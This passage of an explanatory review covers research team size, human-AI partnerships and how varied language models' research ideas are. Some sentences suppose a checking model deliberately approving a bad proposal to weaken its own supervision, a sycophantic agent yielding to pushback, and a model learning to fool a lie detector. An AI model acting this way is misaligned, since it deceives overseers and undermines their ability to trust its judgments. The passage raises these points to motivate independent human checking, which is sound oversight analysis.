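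Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references. Teams were still more likely than solo authors to write papers in the lowest 5% of D, especially teams of ten or more. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't test whether small teams are more likely to write the most disruptive papers, which is the part of the 2019 finding that people usually quote. That question remains unsettled, and even the direction of the effect depends on how researchers adjust for references.

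### Who is on the team

Some researchers think the makeup of a team matters more than its size. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, studied 14.3 million papers in 19 fields and attribute 75–85% of the relationship between team size and disruption to "collaborative synergy". They inferred synergy from how common each team size is in a field, assuming that scientists choose the sizes that work best, and did not observe how well any team worked together. Within a field, a team's synergy score therefore depends only on its size, so the result can't separate the effect of synergy from that of size. Size also had a direct effect in 18 of the 19 fields.

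Zheng and Hou's comparison of individual authors is more useful. Papers scored higher on disruption when the team included someone whose earlier work was disruptive, and lower when it included someone whose earlier work was highly cited. Zheng and Hou matched similar teams before comparing them, but people with disruptive records may choose problems where disruption is easier.

In *Beginner's Charm*, Kamal and Baten (2025) studied authors who had never published before. In 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020, teams with a larger share of beginners were more disruptive at every team size, and the disadvantage of large teams shrank as that share rose. The correlation is weak (0.11), so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in disruption. Beginners' papers may also have shorter reference lists, which would raise their disruption scores. But teams with more beginners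 also combined sources from journals that rarely appear together, a similar pattern in a measure that doesn't use later citations. These teams cited less popular work too, though not older work.

How a team divides its thinking may also matter. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used authors' descriptions of who did what to calculate the share of each team that helped lead the research, for example by conceiving or designing it. They trained a model to estimate that share for 16 million other papers. The same person, on a team of the same size, did more disruptive work when a larger share of the team helped lead. But *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of team hierarchy in East Asia, notes that different definitions of leadership have led to opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation.

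### When colleagues work far apart

Distance may have a similar effect to hierarchy. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu used 20 million papers and 4 million patents to compare teams in one city with teams spread over several. The share of papers with a D above zero was 28% for teams in one city and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometers apart. Much of that gap came from other differences between the teams. After they controlled for field, period, team size and the individual authors, among other things, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%.

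Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Early ideas are often half-formed hunches, which colleagues can work out more easily in the same room. Once an idea is clear enough to write down, distance matters less. Scientists' own reports of what they contributed fit this explanation. The same scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time on a team in one city and 51% of the time on a remote team, but was about equally likely to perform experiments on both. Remote teams also involved junior people less. On these teams, two authors conceived the research together 33% of the time when they had equal citations, but 23% of the time when one had about 10,000 times as many as the other. This difference in status hardly mattered on teams that shared a city.

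Petersen and colleagues criticize this study too, because it doesn't control for the number of references. Counting only whether D is above zero avoids the problem of famous references, which shrink a score without changing its sign. But a longer reference list can still move citing papers from nᵢ to nⱼ and turn a positive score negative. After controls, the gap is less than one percentage point, so even a small bias of this kind would matter. The change in who conceives the research doesn't depend on D and is better evidence for the explanation.

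### Is one researcher with many agents a small team?

These studies all describe human teams whose work was published by 2020. None of them tested AI agents, so applying the findings to agents is an inference. The studies also measure team size by counting authors, so a researcher who ran fifty agents and signed the paper alone would count as a team of one. Whether that person's work would resemble other solo work depends on why team size matters.

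There are good reasons to treat a researcher and their AI agents as a small team. An agent adds labor and knowledge to a project, as a colleague does, but the researcher doesn't need its agreement. Suppose a researcher suspects that everyone is testing for deception in the wrong way. Ten human colleagues might reduce the plan to something they could all accept, whereas a researcher with ten agents can just try it. The pressure to keep succeeding may also ease, because a failed project uses computing time but doesn't leave a student without a paper. Some of that pressure would return if the agents needed a large computing budget, since the researcher would have to justify it to a laboratory or a funder.

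In Wu and colleagues' account, a large group can wear down an unusual idea. A researcher who works alone with agents would avoid that pressure to compromise, but could also lose some of the criticism that colleagues provide when an idea is bad. An agent can criticize a plan if the researcher asks, but a sycophantic one may give in as soon as the researcher pushes back.

In other ways, the arrangement looks more like a large team. Ten agents can produce results faster than one person can think about them, so somebody still has to divide up the work, check it and fit the pieces together. The team may also be very hierarchical. If one person has all the ideas and nine agents carry them out, only a tenth of the team is leading, compared with an average of 38% for *Nature* papers in Xu and colleagues' data. If the agents also propose hypotheses and design experiments, the share could reach 100%,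 so the comparison depends on what the researcher delegates as well as the number of agents.

An AI might also favour popular sources, as large teams do. Famous papers come up far more often than obscure ones in a language model's training text, so its suggestions probably lean towards famous ones. A preference for recent work is less certain. Without a search tool, a model can't draw on anything published after its training, while with one it may find mostly new papers. Researchers can change which sources an AI uses more easily than they can change a human team's habits. An agent told to read forgotten papers from the 1970s could get through hundreds in the time a person needs for a few. The risk of narrow reading is greatest when researchers accept whatever the model suggests first.

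The findings on beginners don't transfer well to AI. An agent may be new to a project, but it has already been trained on much of the standard literature, which makes it more like a well-read senior colleague than a first-time author. If laboratories replace junior researchers with agents, they could lose the people whom Kamal and Baten associate with less popular sources, which would make their teams less disruptive as well as smaller.

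Writing to an agent is somewhat like remote work, because the agent has only what the researcher can put into words. A suspicion that a model's honest answers sound rehearsed is hard to explain in an instruction, but a colleague watching the same screen might notice it too. OpenAI's agents do very little of the high-level planning, much as distant members of a human team help less with conceiving the research. Unlike a distant colleague, an agent accepts vague questions and answers within seconds, so a researcher can go back and forth with it until a hunch becomes clear.

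If Huang and Xie are right that larger teams are more disruptive, small teams don't have an advantage here. They don't claim to know the cause, but they mention division of labor, specialized resources and the ability to combine knowledge. Agents could give a solo researcher some of each. But ten copies of one model are not equivalent to ten specialists, and Wen and colleagues' agents converged on a few directions when nobody gave them different starting points. The benefit of an agent with different skills is separate from the benefit of having more agents.

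Citations won't show any time soon which comparison fits alignment research better. If small teams' papers need ten years to show their effect, as Lin and colleagues argue, the disruption scores of papers written with agents in 2026 won't be reliable until about 2036.

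## When do two partners with different skills do better than either alone?

A partner with different skills can supply something a researcher lacks, while ten copies of one model give the researcher more labor. Human teams with varied expertise do better on some measures, but because people choose their teammates, it is hard to tell how much the variety contributes. With AI, experimenters can test the person and the model separately and then together. On average, the pairs have done better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone.

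### What different expertise does for human teams

Zheng, Li and Wang (2022), in *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact*, measured how far apart co-authors' backgrounds were in 23 million papers and 4 million patents. They compared the fields in which two people had published before, and treated fields as related if their papers cite similar literature. The distance between two people is

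d = √(2 − 2s),

where s is the similarity of their publication records. Two people with the same record have s = 1 and a distance of 0. If s is 0.2, the distance is 1.26, close to the maximum of 1.41. A team's score is the average over all its pairs. The team that trained a neural network to recognise skin cancer scored 1.00, in the top 2%. A team of computer-vision specialists who wrote a famous paper on image recognition scored 0.08, in the bottom 5%, so a team can clearly succeed without varied expertise.

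Among teams of five or more, papers by the most varied fifth of teams averaged 31 citations in ten years, 40.9% more than papers by the least varied fifth. After two years there was no significant difference. The later advantage came mostly from citations in other fields. Varied teams also scored higher on the disruption index, though that measure has problems. But in engineering and mathematics, which are closer to alignment research than biology is, the link between variety and long-term citations was not significant and was sometimes negative.

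Selection could explain part of the advantage. Working with someone from a distant field takes effort, so people may do it only when they have an unusually good idea. Zheng and colleagues compared teams of equal size, but they describe their results as correlations.

One way to separate the effect of a partnership from its members' individual performance is to look at what each publishes without the other. For about a million pairs of scientists in nine disciplines, the two separate citation records, after an allowance for luck, explain between 31% and 51% of the variation in how well the pairs do together. Roughly half of the pairs with enough papers to judge perform about as expected, and the rest do better or worse. Differences in research interests are not consistently related to which pairs do better. The sample is also selective, because only pairs with many joint papers can be judged,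 and people who work badly together rarely write many. A pair can also beat expectations without showing complementarity, because the expected result is a kind of average of the two partners and can be lower than what the stronger one achieves alone.

The breadth of each partner's knowledge may matter as well as the difference between partners. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues called a scientist a specialist if at least half of their papers fell into one of 292 fields, and a generalist otherwise. They compared interdisciplinary teams made up entirely of generalists with those made up entirely of specialists. Generalist teams were 31% more likely to write a paper in the most disruptive 5%, after controls for team size, year and average career age. Generalists may find it easier to understand colleagues from other fields. They may also be more adventurous,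 which the controls wouldn't capture. Unfortunately, the study left out mixed teams, and a specialist working with a language model trained on text from many fields would be a mixed team.

The most careful evidence on selection comes from a study of wages. *The value of complementary co-workers* (Neffke, 2019) used records of the Swedish workforce from 2001 to 2010 to distinguish two relationships between people's training. Two kinds of education have high synergy if people who have them often work in the same establishment, and high substitutability if they lead to the same occupations. For example, doctors and medical secretaries work together but can't replace each other. An increase from the 10th to the 90th percentile of synergy with one's co-workers went with 18.1% higher wages, and 47.7% for college graduates. The same increase in substitutability went with 4.8% lower wages.

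Able people may end up in well-matched workplaces, so Neffke also compared the same person's wages in different jobs, and different people's wages in the same workplace and year. The pattern held in both comparisons, and a further method meant to isolate cause and effect gave larger estimates. Wages are an indirect measure of good work, though, and Neffke's sample for this analysis contained only men in the private sector. His distinction is still useful for thinking about AI, because an AI partner can differ from a researcher in many ways without being able to do what the researcher needs done.

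### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results from different tasks, they used a standardized difference called Hedges' g. Leaving aside a correction for small samples, it is

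g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation.

Against people working alone, the pairs scored g = 0.64, a medium to large improvement. Against the better partner they scored −0.23. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The result depended heavily on the task and on which partner was stronger:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner (g) |
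|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a hotel review is fake or real. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, and its confidence interval includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks the AI can do the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision experiments both partners made the whole decision and the human then chose between their answers.

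Picking well requires knowing when the other partner is right. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people overruled the AI too often or at the wrong moments. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task are probably better at noticing when the AI has made a mistake.

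Most of the AI in these experiments was far weaker than the models of late 2026, and much of it could only classify things. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That hinted that newer systems might do better, but an October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), did not bear it out. The update covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. Pairs still beat people alone (g = 0.53) and lost to the better partner (g = −0.35).

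The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. In those experiments, the AI alone clearly beat people on decision tasks, while the two were more evenly matched on creation tasks. Pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones too.

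The older results may still matter as models improve. In the 2024 data, human-AI pairs fell furthest short of the better partner working alone when that partner was the AI, and the AI is now the stronger partner on many more tasks. If people still make the final decision in the same way, the losses could grow.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included feedback to participants on whether their answers were correct. Without such feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, pairs tended to do better than the better partner alone (g = 0.30, though the range of plausible values includes zero). With explanations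 but no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

If Berger and colleagues are right, alignment researchers should learn to work with AI fastest on problems where every run ends with a score. On conceptual problems, they may use a model for years without finding out which of its suggestions were wrong.

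### One partner proposes and the other checks

Dividing the work lets each partner do what it is best at. Suppose a research result needs a good proposal and a correct check of that proposal. A human proposes something good 30% of the time and judges proposals correctly 90% of the time. An AI proposes something good 60% of the time but judges correctly only 50% of the time, which for a yes-or-no verdict is no better than tossing a coin. If the quality of a proposal doesn't affect how accurately either of them judges it, the chances are:

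| Who proposes | Who checks | Good proposal accepted | Bad proposal accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 27% | 7% |
| AI | AI | 30% | 20% |
| AI | Human | 54% | 4% |
| Human | AI | 15% | 35% |

When the AI proposes and the human checks, the pair gets a good result 54% of the time, compared with 30% for the better partner alone. The pair also accepts fewer bad proposals than either would alone. Swapping the roles gives the worst outcome in the table, so partners with complementary skills can do much worse together than either would alone if they split the work the wrong way.

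The gain depends on the human continuing to judge independently. A researcher who reads the AI's case for a proposal before thinking about it may gradually come to judge as the AI does. If that happens, the researcher's accuracy falls to 50%, and the pair is back at 30%. An outside observer would see no change, because the AI still makes the proposals and the human still approves them.

Even a careful human can be less accurate when judging strange proposals. Someone who judges familiar ideas correctly 90% of the time might manage only 60% on ideas from an unfamiliar field, which would bring the pair down to 36%. An AI that suggests things people would never have thought of has more to offer, but its suggestions are harder to check.

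### AI that looks where scientists don't

Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, proposed building AI to make such suggestions. They start from the wisdom of crowds, the observation that a group's combined judgment can be very good if its members think independently and differently. An AI that imitates scientists adds one more member who thinks like the rest.

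One example of a useful outsider is Don Swanson, an information scientist. He noticed that one group of papers connected Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, with thick blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody worked in both areas, so nobody had suggested fish oil for Raynaud's. Later experiments supported the idea.

Sourati and Evans automated the search for such gaps. Their program scores each possible pairing of a material with a useful property, or of a drug with a disease, in two ways:

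- Plausibility is how closely the literature associates the two, based on embeddings of the words in published papers.
- Inaccessibility to humans is how many steps separate the two in a network that links authors to the things they have written about. If no chain of colleagues connects a drug with a disease, researchers are unlikely to think of them together.

A setting called β, which runs from −1 to 1, determines how the program combines the scores. Negative values favor ideas that scientists are likely to have anyway, and positive values favor ideas they are likely to miss. At zero, whether scientists are likely to have an idea has no effect.

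In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023), the program predicted scientists well when it imitated them. Between 36% and 38% of the COVID-19 treatments it picked from the earlier literature entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for a method that looked only at the content of papers. To test the opposite setting, Sourati and Evans gave the program literature from before 2001 and checked which of its suggestions scientists later published. As β rose, scientists published fewer of the suggestions, and for most properties they took longer to publish the ones they did.

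A late discovery shows only that an idea was unfamiliar, so Sourati and Evans estimated value separately, using physical calculations for the materials and maps of protein interactions for the drugs. As β increased, the chance that scientists would find an idea fell quickly, but its estimated value stayed fairly steady until β reached about 0.4. The most promising range was 0.2 to 0.3, where ideas were unlikely to occur to scientists but still looked valuable.

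The test did not include making the materials or giving the drugs to patients, and such calculations were available for only about 45% of the properties. Some gaps in the literature may exist because people tried an idea, failed and published nothing. Pairing a drug with a disease is also a much simpler kind of idea than a new way to supervise an AI system.

The method also has trouble with machine learning, where researchers move between topics so freely that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the network with a model trained to estimate which combinations of ideas existing researchers are in a position to propose. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas, scored all 3.4 million combinations of three, and kept those that looked coherent but unlikely to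 occur to anyone. Using only data from before 2025, the program could identify combinations that first appeared in 2025 papers. For strictly new combinations, its success rate was 3.24 times chance. The result is modest, but the field is close to alignment research, and in blind ratings the ideas were about as good as those from leading models.

Researchers must also be willing to pursue an AI's unfamiliar ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on puzzles from the scientists' own papers (*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, 2026). The scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue an AI's hypothesis however highly they rated it. A program that deliberately avoids familiar ideas will therefore produce the kind of hypothesis these scientists liked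 less.

A human partner also contributes less when an AI's ideas are too unfamiliar to understand. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes a "cultural alien", whose ideas are unfamiliar but understandable, from AI whose predictions no human scientist could understand. Sourati and Evans's program is the first kind. With the second kind, a human could still test the predictions by experiment but couldn't check the reasoning behind them. That would be a serious loss in alignment research, where many of the most important claims are about situations nobody can safely test.

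### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher who writes as Janus, proposed a closer partnership in which alignment researchers use a language model as an extension of their own thinking instead of handing tasks to an AI assistant. The proposal involves base models, which have not gone through post-training and continue whatever text they receive. With a tool such as Loom, a researcher writes a few lines, generates several continuations, picks one, edits it and generates more from there, building a tree of possible lines of thought.

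Here the model proposes continuations a few sentences at a time, and the researcher checks them. If each continuation independently has a 10% chance of containing something useful, ten of them have about a 65% chance of containing at least one useful thing, though the researcher still has to recognise it. Dupuis and Janus argued that humans are good at keeping a goal in mind over a long project, while base models are good at producing many varied continuations. In their view, turning models into autonomous assistants would lose some of that variety and create the kind of agent that alignment researchers worry about. Keeping the human in charge of every choice was meant to avoid both problems.

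The evidence is thin. The proposal relied on the experience of people who had spent a lot of time with base models, not on a comparison of their research with anyone else's. The 2024 meta-analysis found a gain on creation tasks, which offers some indirect support, but those experiments didn't involve anything like Loom.

The people who enjoy this way of working and become good at it may be unusual, so others might not have the same success. A researcher who selects every branch can steer the model back towards what they already believe and end up with a more fluent version of their own ideas. Hours of reading a model's continuations may also change what seems sensible to the researcher. Dupuis and Janus themselves worried that the same methods would help people make AI more capable as well as safer.

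Speed has become a bigger problem since 2023, because a person who chooses every paragraph can't keep up with agents that work for hours without supervision. Researchers can still steer less closely, for instance by giving agents human ideas as starting points, but then the model no longer extends anyone's thinking in the essay's sense. Cyborgism probably suits the early, conceptual part of a project best, when there is no score for an agent to improve and the researcher is still working out the question.

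### What if the AI is better at everything?

Suppose a later model proposes well 80% of the time and checks correctly 95% of the time, while the human stays at 30% and 90%. The AI alone now gets a good result 76% of the time, compared with 72% when the human does the checking. The pair used to be complementary but now does worse than the AI alone, although the human is as good as before.

The principle of comparative advantage, a standard idea in economics, explains why the weaker partner may still be useful. Two parties can produce more together even if one is better at everything, as long as the weaker one takes the work at which its disadvantage is smallest. Suppose the AI can write 12 proposals an hour or check 12, and the human can write one or check six, with equal quality. Alone, the AI finishes six checked proposals an hour. If the human only checks, the AI can spend three quarters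 of its time writing and the rest checking, and together they finish nine.

But this works only while the AI's time is scarce. A second copy of the model would add six proposals an hour, twice what the human adds, and if the copy costs less than the human's salary, a laboratory has little reason to hire the human. Comparative advantage also concerns how much work gets done, so it gives no reason to expect any single result to be better.

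Two partners who make different errors can produce a better result together than either would alone. Suppose the stronger model misses 5% of bad proposals when checking them and the human misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated and both must approve a proposal, only 0.5% of bad proposals get through. If the human misses everything the model misses, 5% get through, the same as with the model alone. Requiring both approvals also rejects more good proposals. If the same error rates apply to good proposals, and those mistakes are also unrelated, approval of them falls from 95% with the model alone to about 86%. That loss may be too large for a routine experiment but well worth accepting when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

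The evidence for this kind of gain is stronger than the evidence for most forms of human-AI teamwork. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has often worked better than either alone. The losses in the meta-analyses come from a different arrangement, in which people usually see the AI's answer first and then decide whether to follow it.

The human has a further role in alignment research, because the research sometimes tests whether the AI itself can be trusted. A model that scores 95% on test cases might deliberately approve a bad proposal that would weaken its supervision. A less accurate human without that motive can catch an error the model would never report, but only by understanding the proposal and judging it before reading the model's verdict.

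## How varied are the research ideas that language models produce?

How much AI research assistants homogenize a field depends partly on how varied their suggestions are. In most experiments so far, language models' ideas have scored well individually but covered a narrower range than people's.

### Novel individually, repetitive in bulk

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 language processing researchers to write or review proposals. Of these, 49 wrote one proposal each on a topic such as factuality or safety. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide where they came from. Reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since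 most thought of theirs during the study and, on average, they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas, near the middle.

The agent first generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, from which to find its best proposals. Its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Si and colleagues then compared the ideas' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Removing duplicates left about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%.

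Suppose a model draws at random from N equally likely ideas. After 4,000 draws, it will have produced about N(1 − e^(−4000/N)) different ones. For that to equal 200, N must be about 200, so another 4,000 draws would add almost nothing. A real model would still produce a few rare ideas, but the total in the experiment did level off. The experiment had no comparable pool of human ideas, so we can't tell from the 5% how quickly people would start to repeat themselves.

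The higher novelty scores did not last once experts carried out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 experts an idea each from the first study, 19 of them human and 24 from the AI. The experts could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

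| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Both studies used a model from mid-2024, so they are a poor guide to the quality of AI ideas today. Most later studies also judge proposals that nobody has carried out, so the weakness in the method that these two studies exposed still matters.

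### The same prior work, different kinds of idea

Embeddings can show that two ideas are close together, but not what they have in common. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked at the kinds of idea that people and models produce from the same starting material. They used 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. The procedure had four steps:

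1. A language model summarized each paper's central idea as a motivation and a method.
2. It then worked backwards to find roughly four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to the idea.
3. Nine other model settings each received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea.
4. The model GPT-5.4-mini labelled every idea, human or AI, by the opportunity it pursued and the kind of method it used.

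There were seven kinds of opportunity. Research on detecting lies could offer all of them:

| Opportunity | Example |
|---|---|
| Puzzle or contradiction | Two lie detectors disagree about the same model |
| Missing explanation | Nobody knows why a detector works |
| Mismatch of scope | A detector has worked only on short answers |
| Missing evidence | No benchmark covers lies in long tasks |
| Bridge | Work on lie detection and on debate has developed separately |
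| Failure or risk | A model can learn to fool the detector |
| Limited resources | The detector costs too much to run on every answer |

The seven kinds of method were combining existing approaches, extending an approach to new conditions, making it more robust, deriving something formally, measuring a phenomenon, building a system, and searching for a better solution.

The models strongly favored bridges. In the results below, "normalized entropy" is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, log₂ 7, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Raising 7 to the power of the normalized entropy gives the equivalent number of equally used kinds.

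| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by a bridge | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalized entropy of opportunities | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Equally used kinds of opportunity | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Normalized entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |
| Equally used kinds of method | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

In a closer analysis of two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of their ideas and 2% of the human ones. People were ten times as likely as the models to replace one component of an existing method. Given the same prior work, the two models' ideas were more similar to each other (0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78), even though the models come from different developers.

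Narrow ideas weren't always vague or superficial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overproduced bridges, even though the labelling model rated its ideas as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones. Reasoning at length before answering made the concentration worse in both models tested, and raised Qwen3-8B's share of bridges from 50% to 71%.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Published papers are a selected sample of human ideas, because reviewers have filtered them and authors often settle on a motivation after seeing the results. A project that began by combining two methods may end as a paper about the one component that worked. Proposals that people wrote before doing experiments would be a fairer match. The human sample also contains thousands of authors, while each model is a single source, and a single researcher would have favorite approaches too. But it is reasonable to compare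 one model with a whole community if that community relies on the model for ideas.

The task itself may also encourage bridging. Anyone given six papers and asked for one idea may try to connect them, and the prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature". Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other wordings, but those prompts still started from a set of related papers.

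One of the nine models tested also produced the labels. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and agreed closely with them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They could see the model's labels while judging, which may have increased agreement. Still, labelling errors would have to be very lopsided to turn 12% into 47%.

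Each model also had only one attempt, with no feedback or revision, and developers have since released more capable models. But greater capability may not make the ideas more varied. In all three families where the study included a smaller and a larger model, the larger one had a lower entropy of opportunities, though the pattern for methods was mixed.

### Do different models have different ideas?

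*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) asked language models 100 open-ended questions of the kind users ask chatbots, and collected 50 answers per question from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. Different models' answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, so switching to another model often changed little.

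That baseline exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using pairs of answers that address the same question but express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Same-question pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. The same doubt applies to the 5% figure for distinct research ideas, which also depends on a cut-off of 0.8, though with a different embedding model.

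When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have learned this habit from them. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small one through crowdsourcing but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

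Research on product ideas has a human baseline. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas from a university design course with 200 from GPT-4. The average similarity was 0.22 among the human ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 among GPT-4's, depending on the prompt. When a language model rephrased all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so style explained little of it. GPT-4's ideas were also seven times as likely to be among the 10% that potential customers most wanted to buy. Models' ideas were also less varied than people's in data from three other groups, although one gap was small (similarity was 0.19 for GPT-3 and 0.17 for people).

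### Why coding agents looked more varied

Agents that analyse data give a more encouraging result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole project 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical analyses and Codex ran 359, while 20 of the human teams ran 342.

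Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 possible choices in each analysis, such as which countries to include. They measured the similarity of two analyses as the number of choices both made divided by the number that at least one made:

| Pair of analyses | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Both by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Both by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Both by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by each agent | 0.55 |
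| Claude Code and a human team | 0.38 |
| Codex and a human team | 0.45 |

By this measure, Claude Code was about as varied as the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex also matched human diversity, but the number of analyses it ran supports that conclusion better than how similar those analyses were. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams, and both chose from a narrower range of country samples.

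Analyses may vary more than research ideas partly because an analysis requires many separate choices. Suppose an agent makes ten independent yes-or-no choices and picks the usual option 80% of the time. Two runs agree on any one choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but on all ten with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. The analyses almost always differ, even though the agent has a strong preference at every step. Asking for a single idea is more like asking for one of these choices, so the answers mostly reflect the agent's preference.

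Statistical practice also encourages variety, because analysts are supposed to check whether a result holds under different methods. Much of Claude Code's variety came from such checks. But all 20 of its plans included a comparison of different sources of immigration data, so 20 researchers using it might each get a broad analysis that is much like the others. People had already chosen the question and the data, so the experiment measured variety in methods, whereas Chen, Zhao and Cohan also measured variety in the reasons for doing research.

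### Where the narrowness comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking one at random according to those probabilities, so every idea has some chance of appearing. During its first stage of training, a model learns to give high probabilities to whatever is common in a huge collection of text. Developers use much of the same public text, and some also train on answers from other companies' models, so their models learn similar probabilities.

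*CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a test in which models list words that are as unrelated to one another as possible. The words "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common choices in all three model families tested. Shared training data could explain this overlap, but developers rarely publish enough about their training to confirm it.

Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. If two ideas are equally good, the more familiar one gets the better rating, and the model becomes even more likely to produce it.

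A common form of this training in effect multiplies an answer's original probability p by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to where it started. Suppose five ideas are equally good, but raters' taste for the familiar adds α ln p to the reward of each. The new probability is then proportional to

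p × e^(α ln p/β) = p^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, training squares the probabilities:

| Idea | Before | Squared | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 2.01 bits | | 1.51 bits |

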